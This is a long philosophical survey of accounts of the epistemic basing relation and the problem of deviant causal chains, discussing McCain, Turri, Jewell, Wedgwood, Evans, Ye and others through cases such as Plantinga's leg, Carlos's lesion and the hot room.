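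The introduction to Syndicate's *A Theory of Evidence and Well-Founded Belief*, a symposium on McCain's 2014 book, explains directness in two ways that are not equivalent. The first is that the evidence must not cause the belief through evidentially irrelevant mental states, and the second is that it must not cause the belief through any other mental state. They differ over intermediate conclusions, which are mental states but are evidentially relevant. The first reading would count ordinary chains of reasoning as direct, but we would then need a separate account of which mental states are relevant.

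In *Infection and Directness in the Interventionist Account of the Basing Relation*, Flowerree describes an employer, Chet, whose case raises a similar difficulty. Chet reads a job application from a man named Trayvon and correctly judges it to be weak. He is unknowingly biased, and would have judged the same application differently under a name that suggested a white applicant. McCain and Flowerree agree that his belief is not doxastically justified. McCain argues that it fails condition 3, because Chet wouldn't hold it if we removed his bias and kept his evidence. Flowerree objects that the bias is a fault in the one mechanism with which Chet evaluates all his evidence, so we couldn't remove it as a separate mechanism. McCain responds that we could vary the name on the application instead. This would reveal the bias, but the rule about states that justify or defeat beliefs doesn't determine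 whether we should represent Chet with one mechanism or two.

A more general rule may be hard to find. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, Franklin-Hall (2016) argues that requiring the causes in an explanation to exhaust the possibilities favours explanations so general that they are nearly vacuous. Balancing this requirement against the stability of the causal relation doesn't yield the explanations that scientists actually give either. A rule designed only for basing could still succeed. Anyone who describes a neural network in terms of variables faces a similar choice.

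### Chains of reasoning

McCain's account also conflicts with the idea that basing is transitive. Suppose Sally believes that p and that p implies q, and she infers q. She then infers t from q and her belief that q implies t. Her belief that p affects her belief that t only through her belief that q, so it is not a direct cause, and McCain has to deny that her belief that t is based on it. Ye has the opposite intuition about a similar case, in which someone infers "p and q" from "p and q and r" and then infers "p". To Ye, the person's belief that p seems to be based on their belief that p and q and r.

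McCain replies that Sally's belief that p is still one of her reasons in a wider sense. It is a reason for q, which is a reason for t, and her belief that t is justified only if she also bases her belief that q on good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the difference between being *dependent on* a belief and being *based on* it.

In Sally's case, the dependence runs through a series of beliefs, each based on the one before. Plantinga's belief about his leg also depends on Sylvia, but it does so through his pain, which isn't a belief and isn't based on anything. Someone who wants basing to be transitive could therefore define a broader relation that consists of one or more steps of direct basing, which would still exclude Sylvia's case. This lets McCain accommodate most of what is appealing about transitivity, so the objection does little to weaken his account.

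### Is evidence ever a direct cause?

If brain events always come between a reason and a belief, a sufficiently detailed model will contain no reason that directly causes a belief. McCain responds by leaving these events out of the model. He imagines that the neural state underlying Sally's reasons produces a second neural state, which corresponds to no mental state, and that this second state produces her belief by a deviant pathway. He thinks she still bases her belief on her reasons, because it doesn't matter if the physical states that realise her mental states behave strangely.

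Flowerree argues that the problem returns even if we leave out the neurons. Evidence alone doesn't produce a belief, because people often have evidence for things they don't believe. Something must prompt them to consider whether p is true, and it must then seem true to them. This seeming activates a disposition to believe that p. If we hold the seeming and the disposition fixed, changing the evidence makes no difference to whether they believe that p. Evidence would then never directly cause a belief, so requiring direct causation would imply that no belief is well based.

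The first step shows only that evidence is not *sufficient* for belief. In McCain's example, a spark needs oxygen to start a fire but is still a direct cause of it. The claim about seemings is more troubling. McCain replies that seemings might themselves be evidence, and that many epistemologists deny that every belief comes from a seeming. In the Syndicate exchange, Flowerree answers that by a "seeming" she means whatever activates the disposition, which need not be evidence. She adds that if seemings were evidence, they would be the only evidence on which anyone could base a belief.

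McCain responds that if a seeming is only this, evidence can be a seeming. A visual experience of a tree is evidence that there is a tree, and it may also be what activates the disposition to believe there is one. This is plausible for perception but less obvious for a juror who weighs weeks of testimony and forms an overall impression of guilt. The testimony can be a direct cause of her verdict only if the causal model has no separate variable for that impression.

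### Deviance in a single link

Wilt's case is a more serious problem because his belief about the lettuce is a direct cause on any reasonable choice of mental variables. McCain can explain why Wilt's football prediction is unjustified, since wilted lettuce doesn't justify it. But McCain's general definition of basing still makes the lettuce Wilt's basis. McCain could accept this and call the lettuce a very bad reason. That seems wrong, because the juror at least trusts her coin, whereas nothing suggests that Wilt thinks the lettuce indicates anything about football.

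This response does not help when the reason is a good one, as in Ye's case, where a glitch leads from "all humans are mortal" to "I am mortal". If we leave the glitch out of the model, the general belief is a direct and actual cause of the particular one and is enough to produce it. McCain's verdict on Sally's strange neural pathway suggests that he would call this basing, but it looks more like an accident that produced the right belief.

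McCain might say that the person lacks a further reason, which is recognition that the inference is valid, though he takes no firm position on whether such recognition is part of what justifies a conclusion. He considers a version of Sally who infers q from p and "p implies q" but uses an invalid rule. She fails condition 2 if her justification includes recognising the valid rule, because this recognition plays no part in causing her belief. Otherwise, she meets the condition. But requiring recognition would not remove the problem, because a glitch could also make the general belief and the recognition jointly cause the conclusion.

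McCain allows that neurological damage may sometimes belong in the model, so the glitch could instead have its own variable. Setting that variable to 0 while keeping the general belief would then remove the belief "I am mortal", so the case would fail condition 3. But ordinary inference also relies on neural mechanisms. If a healthy mechanism had its own variable, setting it to 0 would remove the conclusion in the same way, and no inferred belief would meet the condition. To include the glitch and leave out the healthy mechanism, McCain would already have to know which of them makes a causal chain deviant.

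## Is it enough to require that the cause work through a cognitive ability?

When a brain glitch makes one belief cause another, as in the cases that raise problems for McCain's account, the thinker's ability to reason seems to play no part. Several philosophers have therefore proposed that a reason must cause a belief through the thinker's abilities or habits. This proposal depends on distinguishing an outcome that displays a disposition from one that merely happens because of it.

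### Breaking, boiling and shattering

Turri illustrates the distinction with two accidents. In one, a baby knocks a glass of orange juice to the floor, and the glass breaks. In the other, a dinner companion knocks a glass carafe off the table, and Turri, knowing that glass is fragile, catches it. Fragility helps to explain both outcomes. The juice glass broke because it was fragile, and the carafe survived because its fragility prompted Turri to catch it. But only the breaking *manifests* fragility, because fragility is a disposition to break.

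He also describes a cup of water in a microwave oven. Normally, the microwaves excite the water's molecules until the water boils. In the odd case, they set fire to a badly insulated wire. The fire shuts down the part that generates the microwaves, then spreads to the central compartment and boils the water. Switching on the oven leads to the water boiling in both cases, but it is only in the normal case that we would say the oven boiled it.

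Blake-Turner retells an example from Ernest Sosa that is even closer to a deviant causal chain. Someone drops a fragile vase. A demon who hates to see fragile things hit hard surfaces zaps it at the moment of impact with a ray strong enough to shatter a dumbbell. The vase shatters, as fragile vases do when they hit the floor, and it shatters because it is fragile, since the demon would otherwise have left it alone. But the ray shattered it, so the shattering doesn't manifest the vase's fragility, even though it accords with it.

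### Turri's causal-manifestation account

Turri applies this distinction to belief. On his account, someone believes a claim for a reason if and only if the reason's causing the belief manifests at least one of the person's cognitive traits. A cognitive trait is a disposition or habit of forming or sustaining beliefs (or similar attitudes) in certain circumstances. We habitually take experience at face value, trust what people tell us, and reason from "p" and "if p then q" to "q". We acquire other habits through experience, as a shepherd learns to tell from the look of the sky that a storm is coming. Fallacious habits of inference count too, so the account allows for beliefs held for bad reasons.

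Plantinga has no habit of treating Sylvia's presence as a sign that he is in pain, so his belief about her is not a basis for his belief about his leg. Wilt's football prediction comes from a random malfunction rather than a habit. Turri accepts that these verdicts would change if the stories did. If Plantinga were disposed to treat Sylvia's presence as a sign of pain, it would be quite plausible to say that he based his belief on seeing her.

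One might object that a cognitive trait does manifest itself in the Sylvia case, when the pain makes Plantinga believe that his leg hurts. Turri replies that the whole relation, from the belief about Sylvia to the belief about the leg, must manifest a trait, not just one link in the chain. He points out that dispositions in general work this way. Suppose Turri's musical ability manifests itself in a performance of Mozart, which makes him want to excel at dancing too. He trains and eventually performs a pirouette. His musical ability helped to cause the pirouette, but the pirouette doesn't manifest it.

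The account depends on people having stable cognitive traits. Gilbert Harman and John Doris have argued from experiments in social psychology that people lack stable *moral* traits. In one experiment, seminary students on their way to give a talk about the Good Samaritan passed someone who seemed to need help. The best predictor of whether they stopped was how much time they thought they had. Turri answers that this result counts against the students' generosity only if they noticed the person, remembered what such behaviour means and inferred that the person needed help, so the argument against moral traits depends on people having cognitive ones.

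Turri also sketches a definition that covers machines as well as thinkers. A system's T-relevant features are those that enable it to produce results of type T in a normal environment. The system causes such a result non-deviantly if and only if it manifests at least one of these features in causing it. Suppose a coffee machine malfunctions and catches fire, and the fire happens to boil the water, which drips through the filter and makes a perfect pot of coffee. Nobody would credit the machine with making good coffee, because its coffee-making features didn't produce the result in the way they normally do.

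### Wedgwood, Evans and Schönherr

Ralph Wedgwood's 2006 account of reasoning places a stronger requirement on the disposition. Jewell (2015), in *Believing for Reasons*, a dissertation at the University of California, Los Angeles, explains this account and adapts it to the basing relation. Mental states rationalise a belief, in Wedgwood's sense, if they make it rational to form that belief. In a simple inference, such states directly cause the belief, and do so precisely because they rationalise it. Wedgwood understands this "because" in terms of a disposition to form beliefs on a wide range of subjects in response to whatever rationalises them. People who reason in this way respond to the support itself, so it is no accident that they believe what their evidence supports.

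The account doesn't cover beliefs held for bad reasons, since bad reasons don't rationalise. Wedgwood acknowledges this restriction and suggests that the account might be extended. Jewell considers the problem serious for a theory of basing, because people hold so many ordinary beliefs for bad reasons.

Ian Evans, in a 2013 paper that Jewell also discusses, proposes that a mental state is the basis of a belief if and only if the thinker is disposed to revise the belief on losing that state. The revision must come from the thinker's belief-revision system, which takes in changes in mental states and produces changes in belief. This gives the right result in the Sylvia case, because Plantinga would still believe that his leg hurt if he realised that the woman was someone else.

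Evans imagines a brain tumour that links his belief that he was born in Colorado to his belief that Lynn Hill was the first person to free climb the Nose on El Capitan. If he lost the first belief, he would lose the second too. He denies that he bases one on the other, because the tumour, not his belief-revision system, would cause the change.

Schönherr (2022), in *Doxastic justification through dispositions to cause*, extends this view by asking what a reason must do while the thinker still has it. Causal theorists say that it must produce or sustain the belief. Schönherr argues that a mere disposition to sustain the belief can be enough for doxastic justification. If someone would revise a belief on losing a reason, and is disposed to affirm the belief for as long as they have the reason, then the reason controls the belief, and Schönherr thinks this control is what matters. A belief gains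 nothing of epistemic value when a reason that was only disposed to sustain it starts to do so, so if the belief is justified afterwards, it must have been justified before.

A baseball example from Turri suggests an objection. Curt Schilling pitches brilliantly and the Red Sox win, while Pedro Martinez, who would otherwise have pitched and won, sits in the clubhouse. Martinez makes no difference to this victory. Similarly, a merely backup reason doesn't seem to explain why someone holds a belief, so it is hard to see how they could hold the belief for that reason. But Schönherr can accept this, because he concludes that causal theorists must give up either their account of basing or the popular view that doxastic justification requires basing. Those who give up the popular view can say that a belief is justified by a reason it isn't based on.

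Schönherr sets the problem of deviance aside, and his proposal doesn't solve it. A reason could be disposed to sustain a belief through a shock or a tumour, just as it could actually sustain one that way.

### The reliable runner

Turri's verdict on the walker who slips and sees the birds relies on the walker having no habit of forming beliefs in this way. Ye changes the story so that the believer does have such a habit. Joe runs whenever he believes that he is late for class, and whenever he runs, he believes that he is running. So he is disposed to believe that he is running whenever he believes that he is late. When his belief that he is late causes his belief that he is running, this process manifests a disposition to form beliefs in certain circumstances, which is all that Turri's definition of a cognitive trait requires. Yet Joe's lateness doesn't seem to be his basis for believing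 that he is running.

Turri could reply that this disposition isn't a *cognitive* one because it works partly through Joe's legs. Ye again points out that ordinary inference involves physical events too. This answer doesn't quite address the reply, since neurons, unlike Joe's legs, help to carry out an inference. But to use this difference, Turri would have to explain what makes a physical event part of an inference, and his definition doesn't include such an explanation.

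Turri's treatment of Sylvia suggests a better reply. He says that Plantinga isn't disposed to *trust* that her presence *indicates* pain, not just that Plantinga has no habit of believing he is in pain when he sees her. Similarly, Joe needn't tend to treat his lateness as a sign that he is running. If cognitive traits must be tendencies to treat one thing as a sign of another, Joe's case is not a counterexample. But this notion of a trait is narrower than the one Turri defines, and it brings Turri close to Ye's view, on which the thinker must take the reason to support the belief.

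Wedgwood and Evans have less trouble with Joe's case. Wedgwood requires the reason to cause the belief directly, whereas Joe's belief that he is late causes his belief that he is running through the running itself and his awareness of it. For Evans, what matters is what would happen if Joe stopped believing that he was late. He would probably slow down and then stop believing that he was running, but he would go on believing it until he slowed down.

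Evans's account has a different problem, which concerns the direction of basing. In Jewell's example, Wei believes that her brother is home and that if he is home, his lights are on. She infers that his lights are on. A friend then reports that the house is dark. Wei still trusts that her brother is home, so she gives up the conditional belief instead. She was apparently disposed to revise the conditional belief if she lost her belief about the lights, but she never based the conditional belief on the belief about the lights. Evans might answer that the friend's report, rather than the mere loss of a belief, made her revise it. If she had lost track of whether the lights were on, she would have had no reason to give up the conditional belief.

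Ye also mentions a counterexample to Turri from Patrick Bondy, in which the disposition that manifests is a defective one, such as forgetfulness. We can imagine someone who forgets things under stress and believes that tomorrow's meeting is extremely important. This belief makes them so anxious that they forget the meeting has been cancelled, and they go on believing that it will take place. Their belief that the meeting is important helps to sustain their belief that it will happen, and does so through a stable disposition, but it isn't their reason for thinking that the meeting will happen.

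Jewell describes a man who tends to think badly of himself and his relationships when he is distraught. He is distraught now, and this makes him believe it isn't worth getting out of bed. His belief manifests a disposition to form beliefs in certain circumstances, but he may hold it for no reason.

To exclude these dispositions, we could count as cognitive traits only dispositions that normally yield knowledge when the resulting belief is true. Jewell finds this too strict. Nobody gains knowledge by relying only on bad reasons, so it would follow that nobody believes anything only for bad reasons. Turri needs a definition of cognitive traits that includes a tendency to commit fallacies but excludes forgetfulness and despair, and his definition doesn't do this.

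### Does manifestation already assume a solution?

Blake-Turner discusses the more general complaint that we may need to know whether the reason caused the belief in the right way before we can tell whether the belief manifests a disposition or merely accords with it. If so, appealing to manifestation only restates the problem of deviance.

For illustration, Blake-Turner uses a disposition to treat something as a normative reason. People with this disposition tend to cite the consideration when someone asks for their reasons, and to change course on learning that it is false or irrelevant. Aidan manifests it when he sends his angry email because doing so will feel good, but Diana's trembling finger doesn't. A defender of this kind of account can answer the complaint in several ways:

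- Philosophers disagree about whether acting or believing for a reason involves treating it as a normative reason. This suggests that we can understand the disposition independently of basing.
- We can take manifestation as a primitive notion, one that we don't define, and explain only which disposition matters. Turri takes manifestation as primitive because our easy judgments about glasses and ovens show that we understand it.
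- Manifestation is a much broader phenomenon than basing, so we make progress by showing that deviance is one instance of it, even if we can't define it.

Turri anticipates the retort that we also understand believing for a reason well enough to need no account of it. He answers that it is still worth learning how it relates to causation and dispositions. This seems right, and the breadth of the notion counts in its favour. But we can't always be as confident about minds as we are about vases. We know roughly how fragile things break, and that demons play no part in it. It is much less clear which processes belong to a person's ability to draw inferences, which is why the hard cases about belief are hard.

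Blake-Turner also worries that an appeal to manifestation may make causation redundant. If taking the umbrella manifests a disposition to treat its match with the outfit as a reason, this may be enough to identify the match, among the other good reasons for taking it, as the reason the person acted on. Causal theorists who use dispositions to solve the problem of deviance may therefore weaken the main argument for a causal theory.

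In *Dispositions and the problem of the basing relation*, Vahid argues against existing attempts to use dispositions to exclude deviant chains, but then defends a different dispositional account. The basing relation distinguishes doxastic from propositional justification, so he approaches it by asking how these two kinds of justification are related. He gives a dispositional account of both and claims that it can solve the problem of deviance.

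### Reliable breakdowns

Wilt's malfunction is easy to exclude because it is random. Jewell considers a malfunction that works the same way every time. Ann's faulty cognitive system compels her to believe that people are her friends only as long as she believes something bad about them. She agonises over this compulsion and denounces it, but she can't change it. She comes to believe that her boss, Prabha, is rude, and this belief causes and sustains a belief that Prabha is her friend.

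Jewell uses this example against David Armstrong's 1973 account, but it seems to apply to Turri's too. Ann's compulsion is a standing disposition to form beliefs in certain circumstances, and the whole relation between her two beliefs manifests it. Turri's definition would therefore make Prabha's rudeness Ann's reason for thinking that Prabha is her friend. Jewell thinks this is wrong because the belief results from a fault, not from Ann's ability to believe for reasons.

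Wedgwood can exclude Ann's case, since rudeness doesn't make it rational to believe in someone's friendship. Jewell therefore describes a man named Carlos, whose malfunction produces good inferences. A degenerative disease has destroyed Carlos's disposition to infer "q" from "p" and "if p then q", though his other habits of inference are intact. A lucky brain lesion gives him a disposition to form exactly the beliefs this rule would license. Carlos believes that today is Memorial Day, and that if it is Memorial Day, it is a holiday. Because of the lesion, these beliefs directly sustain his belief that today is a holiday. He seems to have the general disposition Wedgwood requires, but Jewell denies that he believes today is a holiday for a reason.

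Wedgwood anticipates a case like this. He imagines that a neuroscientist implants a compulsion to follow one specific pattern of inference, unconnected to any more general ability. He doubts that someone who followed the compulsion would be reasoning. Jewell agrees about the case but replies that Wedgwood defines reasoning in terms of dispositions, not abilities. Someone can have a general disposition that consists of many specific ones with different physical causes. Even if a separate lesion caused each of Carlos's habits of inference, he would still have a general disposition to believe what his evidence supports.

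Jewell concludes that accounts relying only on direct causes, traits and dispositions cannot handle breakdowns, because a breakdown can act directly and can also give someone a new disposition. Turri's definition for systems has the same difficulty. Suppose a faulty wire in the coffee machine overheats every morning and boils the water without damaging anything. This is a stable feature that enables the machine to make coffee in a normal environment, so the coffee would manifest one of the machine's T-relevant features. After a year of good coffee, though, we might be willing to say that the machine makes it by means of the faulty wire. Some people may feel the same way about Carlos.

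### Does an appeal to function help?

Jewell's solution is to consider what a process is for. Unlike a disposition, a capacity in Jewell's sense always has an aim. A weak heart may be disposed to rupture when blood pressure rises suddenly, but it has no capacity to rupture, because rupturing isn't one of its aims. Believing for a reason is the successful exercise of a capacity to sustain one belief with another, and the function of this capacity is to make beliefs sensitive to normative reasons. A belief is sensitive in this sense when the person would give it up if there were not, or were no longer, sufficient reasons for it.

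This account allows for beliefs based on bad reasons. The function of sweating is to cool the body, but people can sweat without cooling down. Similarly, someone who bases a belief on a terrible reason can still be exercising the capacity to believe for reasons, even though the capacity fails to fulfil its function. Ann isn't exercising this capacity, because her compulsion doesn't have the function of making her beliefs sensitive to reasons. Jewell also imagines that Ann learns to activate the compulsion at will because believing that bad people are her friends helps her stay positive. Ann would then have a capacity to sustain one belief with another, but it would have the wrong function.

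Jewell thinks that Evans needs to appeal to function too. A tumour could alter a person's belief-revision system and give it a disposition to malfunction. A person might also have a system for wishful thinking that drops beliefs when dropping them would be useful. This system revises beliefs, but we can't learn anything about the person's reasons from what it would revise.

Explaining believing for reasons as the exercise of a capacity to believe for reasons may seem as empty as the claim, made by a medical student in a Molière play, that opium puts people to sleep because it has a power to make them sleep. Jewell replies that it is informative to learn that an event is the exercise of a capacity, since people win lotteries without having a capacity to win them. Jewell's account also specifies the function of this capacity and the kind of causal relation it produces.

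One may still doubt that the capacity has this function. Daniel Kahneman's research has found that people rely on rules of thumb that lead to systematic errors about probability, perhaps because quick judgments help them survive. Jewell responds that a capacity can have both a biological function, such as aiding survival, and a cognitive one, such as sensitivity to reasons. That is possible, but we would then need a way to determine its cognitive function. Jewell suggests that facts about function might reduce to facts about natural selection, but selection seems better suited to explaining why a capacity helps us survive.

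The appeal to function improves on Turri's account in one respect, by explaining how a perfectly regular process can still be a fault. It is less persuasive about Carlos. Jewell allows that people with severe brain damage might receive an artificial capacity to believe for reasons, and that this capacity could work through episodes of extreme anxiety. An implant that did exactly what Carlos's lesion does could then enable him to believe for reasons. The implant would differ from the lesion only in its origin, since someone designed it for this purpose. Those who think basing depends on how a person responds to evidence now will find it hard to accept that this difference could matter.

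It is also hard to say when someone is exercising a capacity. Jewell describes an archer who carelessly shoots over a target. The arrow strikes a bird and drops onto the target, so the hit results from her capacity to hit the target but isn't an exercise of it. This applies Turri's distinction between manifesting a disposition and merely happening because of it to capacities. Jewell admits to having no account of what makes a causal process an exercise of the capacity to believe for reasons.

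The gap affects the central examples. Jewell grants that some maladies affect a person's capacity to believe for reasons while others bypass it, and that on one reading of Ann's story, she does believe for the reason that Prabha is rude. Appealing to function helps identify this capacity, but it doesn't settle whether a given belief came from exercising it.

Jewell's account is also narrower than Turri's because it covers only beliefs that rest on other beliefs. Plantinga's belief that his leg hurts rests on a pain, so it would need separate treatment. Jewell sketches a more general account for perception and memory, in which the relevant capacities have the function of producing or sustaining true beliefs.

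### Good reasons and reasons that happen to be good

An account that correctly identifies a person's basis for a belief may still not explain what it takes to believe something for a *good* reason. Blake-Turner presents an argument for this by Lord and Sylvan (2020). Folami knows that Ebele's car is in the driveway, which is good evidence that Ebele has carpooled to work, because carpooling is a good explanation of why the car is there. But Folami infers that Ebele has carpooled from the car's presence and the belief that if Ebele has carpooled, the car will be in the driveway. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Folami would have drawn the same conclusion on a Saturday, when the car would have been no evidence that Ebele had gone to work.

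Blake-Turner adds a parallel case about action. Geri is disposing of a type of bomb that can be defused by cutting the blue wire. Geri cuts the wire because it is blue, but only because of a mistaken belief that cutting a blue wire in the detonator will defuse any bomb. Like Folami, Geri relies on a reason that happens to be a good one.

Lord and Sylvan reject the view that believing for a good reason consists in believing for a reason that is also, independently, good. In Blake-Turner's reconstruction, they argue that believing for a good reason is a distinctive achievement, which requires more than luck, and that the only way to exclude luck is for the person to believe for this reason partly because it is a good one. If so, what the person believes for and whether it is a good reason can't be independent.

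Cunningham (2019) replies that we can keep the two independent and add the condition that the belief not depend on an incorrect rule of inference. This excludes Folami's case, and Blake-Turner notes that forbidding reliance on false beliefs would exclude Geri's. But Blake-Turner doubts that such additions solve the underlying problem. Philosophers added similar conditions to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, but kept finding new counterexamples involving luck. The comparison gives some support to Blake-Turner's doubt, but doesn't prove that every such repair must fail here.

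If Lord and Sylvan are right, Turri's account can be correct about basing and still leave much of doxastic justification unexplained. Folami's habit of affirming the consequent is a cognitive trait, so Turri can say that the car is Folami's reason, but this doesn't distinguish Folami from someone who reasons well. Lord and Sylvan propose two basing relations, one for good reasons and one for other reasons, and explain both in terms of dispositions. On a view like this, Wedgwood's restriction to rational inference is less of a defect, because he could be describing only the relation for good reasons.

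However, it would not be enough for a belief to depend on the goodness of its reason. Imagine a neuroscientist who monitors Folami and blocks each fallacious inference unless the premises happen to be good evidence for the conclusion. Folami's belief about Ebele would then depend on the fact that the car is good evidence, but Folami would be reasoning no better than before. The neuroscientist plays the same role as the demon in the vase example, so Lord and Sylvan's relation for good reasons also needs a distinction between manifesting a disposition and merely according with it.

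## Is it enough that the thinker takes the reason to support the belief?

Carlos's brain lesion makes him form exactly the beliefs that a valid rule would license, but he may have no idea why his premises support his conclusions. Brewer (1995), in *Mental Causation*, describes a similar case. A woman knows there are five boys in a room. A hypnotist has arranged that her next belief, whatever it is, will make her believe there are twelve children in the room. She then sees that there are seven girls. Her belief that there are twelve children depends causally on good reasons for it, but she has no idea why it is right. In Brewer's view, it wouldn't help if the hypnotist stayed with her permanently and installed only true beliefs, because each would still be a blind hunch.

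The woman doesn't seem to take the five boys and seven girls to support her conclusion. Paul Boghossian has proposed that anyone who infers a conclusion takes the premises to support it and draws the conclusion *because* of this. The "because" is needed, since someone could take the premises to support a conclusion and still reach it in some other way. Miracchi Titus and Carter discuss this "taking condition" at length in *What the Tortoise Should Do*. Ye extends the idea from inference to basing in general and tries to explain what the "because" means.

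### Joint causation and the hot room

The simplest explanation, which Ye calls Joint Causation, is that someone bases the belief that p on a reason R if and only if they take R to support p, and this taking and R together cause the belief. This correctly implies that Plantinga doesn't base his belief that his leg hurts on Sylvia's presence, since he doesn't take her presence to support that belief.

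In the counterexample, someone in a hot room gets so excited thinking about the heat and what it supports that they perspire. The reason and their taking it to support the belief have jointly caused their belief that they are perspiring. Joint Causation therefore implies that the belief is based on the heat, but Ye denies this.

Ye also objects that Joint Causation can't distinguish a person's bases from what philosophers call enablers. When someone infers q from p and "if p then q", their bases are these two beliefs. They also accept the rule of inference, modus ponens, but this only enables them to draw the conclusion and isn't one of their premises. If accepting the rule is just a third cause alongside the two beliefs, it is hard to say why it isn't a third basis.

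### The mouse and the cursor

Ye's solution uses a distinction from the philosopher Fred Dretske. When someone clicks a computer mouse, the cursor moves. The click is the triggering cause of the movement, the event that sets it off. But a click has this effect only because engineers built the computer in a certain way, and their work is a structuring cause. A structuring cause arranges things so that the triggering cause will have its effect. (In a trained neural network, the obvious candidate is training.)

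On Ye's account, the reason is a triggering cause of the belief, and the taking is a structuring cause. She also argues that the taking is itself a belief, which gives the following definition:

> Someone bases the belief that p on a reason R if and only if R causes the belief and their believing that R supports p causes R to have this effect.

This explains how bases differ from enablers, because bases trigger the conclusion, while enablers make the thinker able to respond to those bases. The thinker need not take the reason to support the conclusion before they start reasoning. Someone might infer B from A, then notice that B supports C and infer C. Ye requires only that they take A to support C by the time they reach C. Unlike McCain, she can therefore say that they base C on A, even though A doesn't directly cause their belief in C.

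Ye thinks that whether a causal route is deviant depends on *why* it operates, not on *how* it runs. Other philosophers have focused on how it runs, asking whether it is direct, stays inside the thinker's mind, or manifests a habit. Imagine that the same pattern of neural firing leads two people from "all humans are mortal" to "I am mortal". In one person, the firing does this because she believes that the first claim supports the second, so she has made an inference. The other person sees no connection between the claims, and the firing is a glitch.

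This is an attractive way to deal with breakdowns. Carlos's lesion would produce his beliefs whether or not he took his premises to support them, so Ye can deny that he believes for a reason that today is a holiday. She doesn't have to ask whether anyone designed the lesion, or how general or reliable its effects are. The hypnotist's subject fails the same test.

### Must the taking be a belief?

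On a less demanding view, taking R to support p is just being disposed to believe p given R. Ye rejects this because of cases where people learn that their thinking may be faulty. Suppose a detective has fingerprints and testimony that point to Jack as the murderer, then gets evidence that his coffee contained a drug that impairs his reasoning without his noticing. The drug has no bearing on Jack's guilt, so the evidence as a whole still supports it. Yet the detective no longer seems justified in believing that Jack is guilty.

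Ye explains this by saying that someone bases a belief *properly* only if they are justified in believing that their reason supports it. The news about the coffee removes this justification. The news doesn't clearly show anything wrong with a disposition to believe that Jack is guilty given this evidence, because the disposition could be as reliable as before. The same requirement explains what is wrong with Miss Improper, who believes because of a tea-leaf reading that the trial evidence makes the defendant's guilt likely.

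The detective's case gives some reason to think that believing *well* involves a justified belief about support, but less reason to think that believing for a reason always does. Someone could accept Ye's account of proper basing and still hold that a disposition is enough for ordinary basing.

### Children and animals

A two-year-old who sees a tree believes that there is a tree, and this belief seems to be based on what the child sees. But the child probably has no beliefs about whether visual experiences support claims about trees.

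Ye replies that such beliefs are easier to have than they sound. They don't require the concept of evidential support, since believing "if R then p" or "R makes p likely" is enough. They also need not be conscious or explicitly represented. She doubts that any children who are too young even for this properly base their beliefs on experience. Nothing in such a child's mind connects experiences in general with the world, so the experience simply causes the belief. She sees no relevant difference between this child and Joe, who reliably comes to believe that he is running when he believes that he is late.

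The first reply is reasonable, but the second is hard to accept because it would presumably apply to many animals too, and a dog that sees a cat go up a tree seems to have a good basis for believing that the cat is up there. The comparison with Joe is also convincing only if nothing except a belief about support could distinguish him from the child. Evans's test may distinguish them, because Joe's belief that he is running doesn't respond directly to the loss of his belief that he is late. If the child's belief does respond directly to changes in what the child sees, that looks like a relevant difference.

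### What the Tortoise said

Another problem for views with a taking condition comes from Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles". The Tortoise accepts p and "if p then q" but doesn't accept q. Achilles asks him to accept a further claim, that if both of these are true, then q is true. The Tortoise agrees, and still doesn't accept q. Achilles now needs another claim to connect all three with q, and so on without end.

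Joint Causation leads to a similar regress. To exclude the hot room, its defenders could require that the person also take the heat, together with the fact that heat supports the conclusion, to support the conclusion. But this extra thought could also excite the person and contribute to the perspiration in the same way, so they would then have to require yet another thought.

In Ye's account, taking the reason to support the belief puts the thinker in a state in which the premises produce the conclusion. Since the taking has this role and isn't an extra premise, it doesn't need a further premise to connect it with the premises.

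Her account of proper basing faces a separate regress, about justification. Suppose the belief that R supports p must be justified, and is justified only when the thinker properly bases it on a further reason. Then the thinker needs a justified belief about that reason too, and so on. Ye answers that the chain ends with our most basic rules. Someone who believes that the sun will rise tomorrow can say that it has always risen in the past, and that what has been consistently true in the past tends to be true in the future. But they have no further reason to give for believing that the past is a guide to the future. She holds that beliefs in such rules are justified without being based on anything. One explanation she considers is that believing in modus ponens is part of what we mean by "if".

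This explanation suits modus ponens better than predictions about the sun, because it is hard to see which word someone would misunderstand if they didn't expect the future to resemble the past. Ye could instead adopt an alternative she mentions, Crispin Wright's idea that we are entitled to rely on basic rules without having justified them.

### Could the taking set up the link by accident?

Ye's definition requires that the reason cause the belief because the thinker takes the reason to support it. But if a reason can cause a belief in the wrong way, then taking the reason to support the belief can presumably also produce the causal link between them in the wrong way.

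A variant of the hot room example shows this. Suppose a man dreads sweating in public and has long believed that if a room is hot, he is probably sweating. At a party he notices that the room is hot. Because of his belief, this thought makes him panic, and the panic makes him sweat before he can draw any conclusion. He feels the sweat and comes to believe that he is sweating. The thought about the heat triggered this belief because he takes heat to support the claim that he is sweating, so by Ye's definition the heat is his basis. But he seems to believe it because he feels the sweat, just as Plantinga believes that his leg hurts because he feels the pain.

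Requiring the taking to sustain the link as well as create it does not help. If the man stopped believing that heat makes him sweat, a hot room would no longer frighten him, so his belief does sustain the link. It seems correct that the case is deviant because the heat works by producing new evidence, which the man relies on. But this explanation appeals to the causal route, which Ye says is the wrong place to look. She also cannot simply require the taking to cause the link in the right way, because the right way is what she set out to explain. Davidson had a similar problem when he considered giving the climber a further want and found that each new step could go wrong like the first.

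Ye doesn't discuss such cases. Miracchi Titus and Carter raise a closely related problem for Adam Leite, who treats beliefs about support as background conditions of an inference. They argue that a background belief might affect the inference as a mere "widget", their term for a mechanism that produces beliefs without the thinker appreciating why. Otherwise, the thinker must regard the background belief as supporting the inference, and the regress begins again. They don't direct this argument at Ye, but it seems to apply to her account too.

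Paul Moser, whose earlier account resembles Joint Causation, shows some awareness of the difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he requires the reason and the thinker's association of it with the conclusion to sustain the belief in a *nondeviant* manner. He also requires the thinker's awareness of support to produce the relevant disposition nondeviantly. These requirements exclude the man at the party, but they don't explain what makes his case deviant. Until someone explains this without using the notion of deviance, the problem remains open for Ye's account.

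### Taking as a skill

Miracchi Titus and Carter think it is a mistake to treat taking a reason to support a belief as a separate mental state. They compare reasoning with the gymnast Simone Biles walking across a balance beam. She is sensitive to what it takes to get across because she responds to the feel of the beam and to shifts in her centre of gravity, and she doesn't need a further thought that represents what it takes. Similarly, when a competent reasoner who knows p and "if p then q" infers q, their sensitivity to what it takes to know q is part of the reasoning itself.

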